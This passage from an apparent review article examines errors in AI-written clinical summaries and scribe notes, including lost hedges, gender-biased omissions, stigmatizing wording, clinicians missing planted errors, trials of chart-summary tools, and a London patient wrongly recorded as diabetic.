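| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Keep uncertainty | 68% | 63% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Keep uncertainty | 62% | 63% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Plain | 53% | 44% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Keep uncertainty | 59% | 56% | 29% |

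With the plain prompt, about two in five of the findings that the models kept lost their hedge and became definite. The models rarely added doubt, doing so for about 2% of findings. The extra instruction helped a lot, but about a quarter of findings were still overstated. The same models did worse when they rewrote the documents in plain language for patients. Yet when Du and colleagues asked Gemini to label the certainty of phrases, it was correct 78% of the time, which suggests that models often drop hedges they can identify to keep the text short and fluent.

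These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary notes, because Du and colleagues favored documents that expressed many levels of uncertainty. When two of them checked a sample of the software's work, 82% of it was correct. Plain denials such as "no evidence of" made up 35% of the phrases, so the two-in-five figure covers more than suspicions restated as diagnoses.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, found a much more reassuring result. They planted unsupported but hedged diagnoses in old intensive care records and had newer models write hospital summaries from them. When a planted diagnosis reached a summary, it almost always remained a possibility, and no model stated one as confirmed in more than 0.6% of cases. The study used different models, and an LLM judge decided whether a diagnosis was still hedged. A clinician who reviewed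 24 pairs of summaries found ten planted diagnoses that had carried over, all still hedged. Newer models may be better at preserving uncertainty, but nobody has run both tests on the same models.

Keeping the hedge doesn't always preserve the meaning, though. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a patient keeps asking about their cancer returning, so the doctor writes that a return is "unlikely". A model may treat this as a diagnosis the doctor is seriously considering, when the doctor meant to settle the question.

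Summaries can also drop competing diagnoses. Suppose a scan report reads "possible pneumonia; pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", and the summary mentions only possible pneumonia. The summary keeps the hedge but omits the possible blood clot in the lung, which could kill the patient sooner. The models in Du and colleagues' test dropped between a third and a half of all findings. Some of these would have been trivial, and the count doesn't separate them from rival diagnoses.

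Clinicians' edits might show whether AI drafts sound too certain to them. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 62,811 sections of ambient scribe drafts at University of California clinics with the notes that clinicians signed. Where clinicians reworded a sentence, they made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. Their most common substitution was replacing "likely" with "possibly". But the reworded passages were also longer, and based on the published averages, hedging words per hundred words barely changed, from 2.9 to 3.0. Some clinicians also hedge to protect themselves legally, so adding "low suspicion" doesn't prove that the draft was wrong.

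### Dates and sequence

A reader can see a fall in hemoglobin only if the summary includes both values and their dates, and several of the tools described earlier put events in the wrong order. *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* compared human and ChatGPT-4o medical histories of 20 children with orthopedic problems. Three evaluators rated the human histories 5.5 on average for consistency over time and the ChatGPT-4o histories 4.8. The gap was widest for the description of the accident, which depends heavily on sequence.

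AI summaries don't always lose the order of events. When raters in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* preferred the AI version, they generally described it as chronological and neutral. The simulated records in that study may be easier to put in order than the account of an accident.

### The same record with a different gender

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether a person's gender changes how models frame their needs. Rickman took social workers' descriptions of older people's needs from a London local authority and used Meta's Llama 3 to make a copy of each with the gender swapped. Rickman removed records that would not make sense after the swap, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy, and discarded pairs that differed in anything but gendered words, which left 617 pairs. Four models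 then summarized both versions at six different length limits, so any consistent difference between the summaries of men and women had to come from the models.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences in tone, themes or word use. Gemma, a model of similar size that Google released the same year, showed the most. The two older models, BART and T5, showed some. This table gives word counts from Gemma's summaries:

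| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Gemma tended to state men's needs directly and soften women's. It described one man as having a "complex medical history" and the woman with the same record as having a "medical history". In another pair, it wrote that the man went to the hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and that the woman had "subsequent health complications". Gemma also opened women's summaries more often with phrases like "The text describes", which take up space in a short summary and may have pushed out some detail.

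Rickman checked whether the models were inventing illnesses for men and found only 18 invented medical terms across all the summaries, so the difference came mostly from leaving information out of the women's summaries. The woman's summary that mentions "health complications" is true, and a reviewer who never saw the man's version might not object to it. Local authorities allocate care according to need, so a manager who reads her summary could give her less help or leave her waiting longer.

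The average difference was modest, with about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. Rickman did not test whether care managers would decide differently, and it is reasonable to hope, though not certain, that an in-person assessment would correct a first impression. Both 2024 models are also small and out of date. Even so, two similar models behaved very differently on the same records, so a hospital can't assume its own model is fair because another one passed a test.

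The evidence on race is less direct. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews audits of how models answer exam questions, make diagnoses and sort emergency patients by urgency. Most found some bias. In one audit, adding demographic details changed 20.3% of answers across six models. But an audit that used real patients' outcomes found harmful changes in priority linked to homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use, and none linked to race or language. None of these audits tested summarization, so they show that such details can change a model's output, but not how they would change a summary.

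Language may cause problems earlier, when the scribe processes the conversation. Family doctors in *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages.

### Stigmatizing words

A chart's wording can affect how clinicians treat a patient. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* cites research in which terms such as "substance abuser" provoked more negative attitudes than "substance use disorder" and made appropriate treatment less likely. Stigmatizing language may also skew models' clinical decisions. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested this with invented cases, using language that included casting doubt on patients' symptoms or blaming them for not following treatment.

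If a note calls a patient "noncompliant", a summary that repeats the word is faithful to the source but passes on a judgment that may be unfair, perhaps because the patient couldn't afford the drug. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a scoring form for AI summaries that checks separately for stigmatizing language in the original note and in the summary. A hospital can then tell whether its model adds such language, repeats it or removes it.

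Clinicians add some stigmatizing language themselves. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 66,297 sections of ambient scribe notes for a list of stigmatizing terms and found at least one in 21.4% of the AI drafts and 24.0% of the versions that clinicians finalized. Because a word search ignores context, these figures don't measure how often descriptions were unfair, but they don't suggest that human editing makes the wording kinder.

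### What matters to the patient

Models can also present a patient as a set of diagnoses. For *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* (2026), Lizarazo Jimenez, Claros and colleagues asked ten patients and eight clinicians in southwest England what personal information a summary should include. They settled on five areas: daily routines, support from other people, health goals and challenges, emotional health, and sources of meaning. Older patients talked about staying independent and depending on friends for transport. Some linked their values to specific wishes, such as avoiding residential care or not being resuscitated.

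Clinicians wrote example summaries of recorded American consultations about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Five small open models summarized 72 of these consultations, using a prompt the researchers had developed to bring out personal information. The conversations averaged 3.6 patient-centered elements. The best model's summaries averaged 0.8, and 35 of the 72 contained none.

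Without knowing which was which, two reviewers compared each of these summaries with the clinicians' version on a scale from −5 (clinicians' much better) to +5 (AI's much better). The AI summaries averaged −0.6 for completeness but −4.0 for patient-centeredness. A summary could seem nearly complete while missing most of what the patient had said about their life, particularly details about daily routines, support networks and personal values.

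Details about a patient's circumstances can change treatment. The blood thinner warfarin requires regular blood tests, so it suits patients poorly if they rely on a friend to drive them to the clinic. A summary that gives only the stroke risk and kidney function would not show this problem.

Lizarazo Jimenez and colleagues suspect that the cause is training data, because clinical notes concentrate on disease and on what justifies a bill. The largest models they tested had only about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), because privacy rules required the researchers to keep the recordings on their own computers. Larger models may well do better. But these models missed the information even though the prompt asked for it, and many ordinary summary prompts probably don't ask for it.

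### Clinicians also select and frame

Every human summary omits some details and emphasizes others. Clinicians' notes often differ from what was said during the visit, and some make a doubtful finding sound settled. Human framing can also be unkind or biased, as the stigmatizing terms show. It isn't clear that an AI summary's emphasis would be worse than that of a summary written in a hurry by a tired colleague.

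A reader usually knows who wrote a human summary. A family doctor who gets a letter from a cardiologist expects it to concentrate on the heart, and may know that this particular cardiologist worries too much or too little. The letter's emphasis is also informative because the cardiologist examined the patient. If something seems odd, the family doctor can call and ask. The reader of an AI summary can't ask why a stress test came first, and often can't see the prompt that influenced the order.

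Doctors' habits also vary, which gives a patient some protection. Suppose each of four doctors has a 10% chance of playing down a certain symptom. If they judge independently, all four will play it down in only 1 case in 10,000. If they all rely on the same AI summary, and it understates the symptom 10% of the time, all four could miss it in 1 case in 10. The true difference is smaller, because doctors read each other's notes and share some prejudices, and because AI summaries also vary, as Goodman found by repeating prompts. But a second opinion still gives less protection if both doctors started from the same summary.

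One advantage of a shared prompt is that a hospital can test and fix it. Rickman had four models summarize the records of the same 617 people as men and as women, which no hospital could get its doctors to do. Adding one instruction made all three of Du and colleagues' models more careful about uncertainty, and a vendor could make such a change in every clinic at once. But someone has to repeat the tests whenever the model changes. If a care service had switched from Llama 3 to Gemma, its summaries would have described women's needs more vaguely, even with the same prompt.

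## How well clinicians check AI drafts before signing

Errors in AI drafts would matter much less if clinicians reliably corrected them before signing. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition errors are often easy to spot because a misheard word tends to leave a sentence that makes no sense, while a language model's errors usually read as smoothly as the rest of the note.

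There is little direct evidence on how well clinicians check text written by a language model. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) write in *From authoring to editing* that no study has measured whether doctors in training catch the errors in scribe drafts, or whether the notes they sign are accurate. Most of the evidence comes from logs of clinicians' edits and from experiments that gave clinicians other kinds of incorrect AI output, such as replies to patients and mammogram readings.

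### Why readers miss errors

Suppose the invented woman with the painful knee tells her doctor that ibuprofen once made her stomach bleed, and the scribe leaves this out of the draft. The doctor could easily sign it anyway. The draft is fluent and well organized, so nothing in it looks careless. Reading it may also change how the doctor remembers the visit, because the draft's version is now the easiest to recall. The doctor may have ten more notes to sign before going home, and if the last hundred drafts needed only small changes, careful checking has rarely seemed worth the effort.

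These explanations are all plausible, but for AI summaries they are mostly inferred from other research. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely. Raka and colleagues argue that reviewing a note takes less thought than writing one, but they rely on general psychology, such as the finding that people learn information better by producing it than by only reading it. NYU Langone's researchers didn't vary their three-minute limit for editing hospital summaries, so they couldn't measure how much time pressure matters. The idea that rare errors make readers less watchful also comes from research on other kinds of automation.

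Some of the effect may have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A doctor might therefore accept a colleague's faulty summary as readily as an AI's.

### Errors planted in replies to patients

The experiment that most resembles signing a draft used messages to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' questions, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One had a typo in a medication name, one gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one described a child's diabetic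 ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the four errors, and at least 13 missed each one. Only one physician corrected all four. Five caught the ketoacidosis error, and the averages imply that about seven caught each of the others. Physicians therefore missed a potential emergency about as often as a typo, though an experiment this small could not detect a modest difference between types of error.

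Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft but left the error in.

In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% believed the drafts were safe to use and 70% agreed that they were accurate. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance may have dropped because most of the drafts were fine. That is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it by varying the error rate. It also had no group that wrote replies from scratch, and some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even without AI.

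These results apply only partly to summaries. A patient's message is short, so a physician can compare it with the draft reply in seconds, while a chart summary may draw on 359 notes. Errors in a chart summary should therefore be harder to catch. A clinician who signs a scribe's note can remember the conversation with the patient, which Biro's physicians could not do because they had never met the simulated patients. The physicians also knew that no real patient would receive the replies, so they may have read the drafts less carefully than they would at work.

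### Errors left in edited hospital summaries

The most direct evidence on summaries comes from the NYU Langone study. Junior doctors edited both the AI drafts and the physicians' summaries, and the physicians' summaries still tended to contain fewer false statements. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead time-pressed clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now.

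The junior doctors added about 200 characters (roughly 30 words) to the average AI draft and about 360 to the average physician summary. Their edits changed the meaning of the AI drafts about half as much as that of the physician summaries, as measured by software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Small and colleagues take the lighter editing as a sign of the AI drafts' quality. It could also mean that the junior doctors accepted some text they should have questioned.

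Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* presents the remaining errors as an example of that bias. Small told the magazine that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". However, the junior doctors did not know which summaries came from AI, so trust in AI is an unlikely explanation unless they could recognize its style. Fluent writing may have misled them. The AI drafts may also have contained more false statements before editing. The senior physicians compared only the edited versions, so the study doesn't show how many errors the junior doctors removed.

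### How much clinicians edit scribe notes

The University of California, Davis, collected both error reports and editing data in a pilot of an AI scribe in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that 31 volunteer physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18% of those drafts, fabrications in 11.5%, and details from the conversation misreported or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%.

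The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they evaluated and rated most errors as mild or moderate. But 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. If the same rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts in two months would have contained an error this serious. The pilot did not measure how many of these errors remained in the signed notes.

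The scribe's vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

An unedited note doesn't show whether the physician read the draft before signing it. A careful reader could have signed many of the drafts unchanged, since physicians had no concerns about two-thirds of those they evaluated. A physician might also notice a small omission and decide that it isn't worth adding. But someone who signs every draft unread would also leave no edits.

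Heavy editing doesn't prove careful checking either. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 drafts they evaluated a perfect score, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing data. They were probably changing format, style or level of detail rather than correcting errors. Family doctors changed a median of 8.3%, although they reported problems in some of their drafts.

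Clinicians in the same specialty also edit very differently. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians into three groups by how much they changed the everyday and clinical terms in their drafts. Twenty-eight edited heavily, which suggests they restructured whole drafts, four changed almost nothing, and the other 175 fell in between. Specialty did not explain these differences. How well a patient is protected from an AI scribe's errors may therefore depend partly on which clinician signs the note.

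### What they change

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the drafts and final versions of 200 notes that clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, had edited. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties and contained 713 edited passages. The table shows how often these passages involved each kind of content, and a passage could involve several kinds.

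| Content of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medications | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Names, ages and other identifying details | 8.8% |
| Everyday or technical wording | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

Many of the edits could affect treatment. One clinician changed "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra to 500 mg, and another changed a hospitalization to an emergency department visit. A third replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug reaction after blood tests came back negative.

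Clinicians also added details missing from the drafts. Nearly a third of the individual changes were insertions, though many were probably only a word or two. In one neurology note, the clinician added a detailed history of the patient's injury and rewrote the assessment. Hand surgeons replaced general descriptions with measurements for particular fingers. At least some clinicians therefore notice when a draft omits details they routinely record.

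Guo and colleagues found that clinicians change important facts in AI drafts, but they didn't measure what share of the errors clinicians catch. They had no recordings to compare the notes with, so they couldn't tell whether a draft had been wrong or whether the final version was right. They also selected only notes with edits, which excludes any faulty draft that a clinician signed unchanged.

How clinicians edit drafts also varies by product. Zhou and colleagues found that clinicians added doubt more often than they removed it, and that this tendency differed significantly between scribe vendors. A clinician who changes products may need to look for different problems.

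### Students who wrote their own notes first

Clinicians can write something before seeing a draft so that it doesn't shape their memory. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026) reports a study that used this order with 104 first-year medical students at Yale. Each student interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then wrote a note without the scribe's draft. Forty-seven volunteers then revised their notes using one that the scribe Abridge had made from the recording. Senior students scored both versions on ten elements without knowing which was which.

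The AI notes made little difference to the scores for nine of the ten elements. The average score for the tenth, the chief complaint (the short statement of why the patient has come), fell from 69.1 to 59.6 out of 100. The number of students with a fully acceptable chief complaint dropped from 21 to 16, and the number with an unacceptable one rose from 3 to 7.

Talwalkar suggests the likely explanation is that full marks required the duration of the symptoms, which only 8 of the 47 AI notes mentioned in that section. Some students apparently copied the AI's shorter version and lost a correct detail they had already written down. But the fall was only borderline significant. With ten comparisons, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one such result even if the AI notes had no effect.

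More than half of the 47 students agreed that the AI note left out important details. They had an unusual advantage in noticing omissions because they had already written down what they thought belonged in the note. Talwalkar suggests that writing first may have protected their judgment, but this is untested because no group saw the AI note first, as clinicians normally do. The students were also beginners with 48 hours to revise a single note, so the result is weak evidence of how well a doctor with 20 notes to sign would notice omissions.

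### Whether experience protects clinicians

An older experiment on mammograms gives the clearest figures on experience. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The radiologists had to assign each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives these results:

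| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table somewhat overstates the harm, because it compares readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones instead of to readings made with no suggestion. Sánchez adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a real product would make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

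It is hard to say whether clinicians would resist a wrong summary better than the radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about mammograms. Some summary errors are easier to confirm, because a mammogram can be ambiguous but a doctor can check a medication list to see whether a dose is 2.5 mg or 5 mg. However, the doctor has to open the chart to find that evidence, and the radiologists followed the wrong suggestion even with the whole image in front of them.

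A smaller study of mammograms is more relevant to omissions. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to Sánchez. The cancer was still visible on the image, but the readers apparently took the lack of a prompt as reassurance. A doctor might respond similarly to a summary that doesn't mention an ulcer. Sánchez considers this result only a signal, because the study was small and its test set contained unusually many errors.

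In a newer randomized trial, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o through ChatGPT. One group saw the model's ordinary suggestions. For the other group, researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, and these physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on physicians who actually read the errors was probably larger than the average difference between the groups.

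The trial is good evidence that wrong text from a language model can harm physicians' judgment, but it tested advice rather than summaries. A physician can check a suggested diagnosis against the facts of the case, but if a summary misstates those facts, even sound reasoning may lead to the wrong decision. Physicians in the trial also chose whether to consult the model, whereas a chart summary may be the first thing a doctor reads.

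Less experienced doctors may benefit most from AI but also be the most easily misled by it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a model's suggestions, while specialists did not improve. Biased suggestions greatly reduced this benefit. Experience may also help a doctor notice when a chart summary omits an expected fact, such as kidney function.

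### Training, warnings and forced checks

Training is the most common proposal, but the evidence so far is discouraging. All 44 physicians in the ChatGPT trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet the planted errors still misled them. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it. A general course on AI is also different from practice at finding errors in notes.

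Raka and colleagues propose that trainees practice by correcting AI notes with planted errors after simulated visits, starting with obvious mistakes and moving on to notes that are factually correct but emphasize the wrong things. Trainees would also rate their confidence in each review and compare it with the number of errors they found. The comparison could be useful, given how much the physicians in Biro's study trusted drafts whose errors they had missed.

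Nobody has yet tested this training, although trainees have strong reasons to use scribes. Raka and colleagues cite the five-center scribe study, which found that resident physicians spent 94 fewer minutes in the record per eight scheduled hours, a saving about seven times the average for all adopters. In May 2026, Raka and colleagues looked for public information on AI teaching at 25 leading American medical schools and found no curriculum that explicitly addressed ambient scribes.

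Hospitals could also give clinicians more specific instructions. Guo and colleagues recommend checking drafts in a fixed order, starting with the details most likely to cause harm if wrong, such as medication names and doses, tests, patient identifiers and the certainty of diagnoses. This seems better than a general reminder to review the draft, though they did not test it. The routine would help a doctor catch a wrong dose of apixaban, but it would reveal the ulcer missing from the draft only if it also included questions the doctor answers from memory, such as whether the patient mentioned any bad reactions to drugs.

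None of these experiments compared clinicians who saw a warning about AI errors with clinicians who did not. A general warning might also make doctors ignore correct information. In another randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians scored about the same on difficult cases with GPT-4 as without it (76% and 74%), although the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test this explanation.

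Highlighting uncertain statements could direct clinicians' attention more precisely, if they read the highlights. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases and interviewed them about how they used AI. The clinicians tended to scan the model's output for one detail that confirmed their view and then move on. They also disliked probabilistic language, so they might not welcome a summary that gives a percentage for every claim. The study did not measure whether highlighting helps clinicians find errors. Highlighting also seems unlikely to help with omissions, because there is no text to highlight.

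Sánchez cites work showing that a persuasive explanation can increase clinicians' trust without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. As a more concrete safeguard, NYU Langone linked each fact in its AI summaries to the original note, but the links help only if a reader suspects a problem and clicks.

Forced checks make clinicians think before accepting the AI's version. Yale's students had to write a whole note first. In Rahdari and colleagues' study, some clinicians wrote a note to a specialist and then used it as their prompt, which led them to engage more deeply with the model's answer. Neither study compared how many errors clinicians caught with and without the forced step.

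Writing a full note first would also defeat the purpose of a scribe. The doctor might instead record only the patient's allergies, medication changes and plan before seeing the draft, and then be shown where the two differ. For the woman with the painful knee, this would catch the missing ulcer only if the doctor remembered her mentioning it and thought it important enough to write down.

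## Decisions made from summaries and errors carried into later records

A clinician reading a chart summary for a patient they have never met cannot check it against memory, as they could a scribe's note after a visit. Asking the patient may not help either, because some patients are confused, unconscious or unaware of their own test results.

Later chart summaries also draw on signed notes, so an error that one doctor could have caught from memory may reach a colleague who has no way to recognize it.

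### Duke's trial of Scout

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) tested how clinicians work from AI summaries of patients they don't know. Duke Health, a North Carolina health system, built Scout for its own staff. A clinician types a request, and OpenAI models search the patient's record and write an answer that links each claim to its source passage.

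Seven senior physicians from different specialties each designed a task based on real work and chose ten charts they knew. The cancer task, for example, was to prepare a patient's case for a meeting of specialists by filling in a form with the tumor's type and stage and the patient's past treatments and their dates. Twenty participants, including physicians, nurses and transplant coordinators, completed the task for all ten charts in their specialty, which made 200 cases from 70 charts. The researchers excluded anyone who already knew the patients.

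The trial had a crossover design. Each participant used Scout for five charts and the ordinary record software for the other five, in random order. Having everyone work both ways matters in a small trial because some people are much faster than others. The senior physician who had written the task scored the finished forms from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, without knowing who had filled them in or whether they had used Scout.

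A case took 9.67 minutes on average with the record software alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, including the wait for Scout's answers. The table compares the results with and without Scout.

| Measure | Difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | −37.6% | −43.5% to −31.1% |
| Workload, scale 0–100, lower is better | −8.7 | −12.0 to −5.5 |
| Completeness, scale 0–10 | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
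| Accuracy, scale 0–10 | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Relevance, scale 0–10 | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

The researchers compared quality with a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. They decided in advance to accept a loss of up to half a point, so Scout would pass if the whole confidence interval for the difference lay above −0.5. It did for all three scores. Half a point is half the distance between neighboring grades, such as an 8 on the accuracy scale (no clinically significant errors) and a 7 (an error of moderate clinical relevance).

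An average can still hide a few bad cases. If Scout had lowered 4 of its 100 forms from a 9 to a 4, the average would have dropped by only 0.2, and small improvements in other forms could have canceled that out.

The trial is good evidence that Scout saves time on this kind of work, but weaker evidence that it is safe to rely on. Gao and colleagues planted no errors, and they told participants to verify their work in Scout or in the chart. A doctor between patients may not do that. The scores therefore measure Scout and a careful user together, and don't show how many of Scout's mistakes the users caught or would have caught in a hurry.

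Having the same physician write the task, choose the charts and score the answers helps because that person knows what a good answer should contain. But if the physician had overlooked an old drug reaction in the chart, a form that left it out would lose no points. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more than one evaluator per task would have strengthened the results, and they leave a detailed analysis of errors of omission and commission to later work.

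The forms probably also made omissions less likely, since they specified what Scout and the participants should look for. Real users often give Scout less guidance. In a separate pilot at Duke, about 200 staff members sent it 6,641 requests in just over three months, and 54% of these involved a broad summary or general review of the chart. The higher completeness score may not apply to a request like "summarize this patient".

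Participants rated their own performance 4.8 points out of 100 lower with Scout, although the evaluators found no loss of quality. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they have found themselves. This reaction is healthier than the confidence of the physicians who missed planted errors in replies to patients, but the participants may have been unusually wary because they had just been told to verify everything.

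### Two trials of workload

Two larger trials have tested chart summaries in ordinary clinics, but neither appears to have published results by early December 2026. The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), planned to randomly assign 284 outpatient clinicians to Epic's chart summaries or their usual practice for 90 days, starting in February 2026. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* lists self-reported task load as the main outcome, along with others including time spent in the record, job satisfaction and patients' ratings of their care.

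According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the tool can summarize at most 30 notes or 24,000 characters. The character limit is roughly 4,000 words, or about 7% of the median emergency chart in Wisconsin. The software picks recent notes unless the clinician selects others.

The University of North Carolina planned to enroll 150 outpatient specialists in a trial of the chart summary tool Evidently. Half would get the tool at once and half after eight weeks. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden (Evidently)*, the trial measures workload, time and clinicians' experience, and enrolls no patients. Tundra Space's *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden* adds that use of the tool is voluntary and that the vendor supplies the usage figures. The trial was due to start on March 30, 2026, but UNC Health had already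 begun a phased rollout that month. UCLA, by contrast, planned its trial to inform a wider rollout.

These outcomes can show whether clinicians find it easier to prepare for a visit, but not whether they miss more. If clinicians spend less time in the record, the summaries may have answered their questions, or the clinicians may have stopped opening notes they needed. To find out which, researchers would have to review a sample of the patients' charts for missed diagnoses, unsafe prescriptions or repeated tests.

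The results may also apply to a product that clinics are starting to replace. In August 2026, Epic announced Ergo Visit, a newer tool that compiles and summarizes patient information during a visit, according to Healthcare Dive.

### Experiments that measured answers and care plans

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much doctors rely on a summary when they also have the chart. Eight physicians in Boston answered 19 questions about the medical history of each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the chart, and for others they also had an AI summary.

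When they had a summary, the physicians used only the summary for 69.5% of the questions. Their accuracy hardly changed (86.7% with a summary available and 88.1% without). They weren't clearly faster with a summary, taking 9.45 minutes per patient compared with 10.30 without, though seven of the eight said the summaries would save them time. Those who used the summary for more questions finished sooner.

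The physicians' reliance on the summary did no measurable harm here, but the conditions were favorable. Verma and colleagues designed the summaries around facts that matter in heart failure, then asked the physicians about heart failure. They did not plant errors, so the study can't show what would have happened to those 69.5% of answers if the summary had been wrong. The physicians relied on the summary least when asked about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common group of heart drugs (27.6% of those questions). They may have been cautious about drug safety, or the summaries may often have lacked the answer.

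A Norwegian trial came closer to measuring decisions. Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes*, had physicians write a case summary and a care plan for each of three real patients with complex needs. One group had notes from a single source, such as a hospital, another had notes from several sources, and a third had those notes plus summaries and visual displays.

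Ninety physicians contributed data. Those with the summaries and displays scored 6.5 points higher than those with only the notes from several sources (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 9.8) and took no longer. Extra notes alone made no measurable difference. This is a strong argument for good summaries, since it suggests that doctors with many notes and little time gain little from the additional text.

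However, Steinsbekk and colleagues do not say that a language model wrote the summaries, and the trial can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the displays. The main score also combines the case summaries with the care plans, so better case summaries may account for some of the gain.

Gourabathina and colleagues' experiment measured medical students' decisions but had no correct answers to judge them by. None of these studies ran a more direct experiment, in which two groups of doctors would get the same summary of the woman with the painful knee, except that one group's version would leave out her ulcer. The experiment would count how many doctors in each group prescribed an anti-inflammatory and how many opened the chart first.

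### The London patient recorded as diabetic

The best-documented case of a false summary affecting later care comes from London. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) reports that a healthy man in his mid-twenties who had never had diabetes received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with the condition.

The next day he went for a routine blood test he had already booked. The nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his record together. He later requested the full record and traced the diabetes diagnosis to an entry marked as generated by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps practices process incoming documents.

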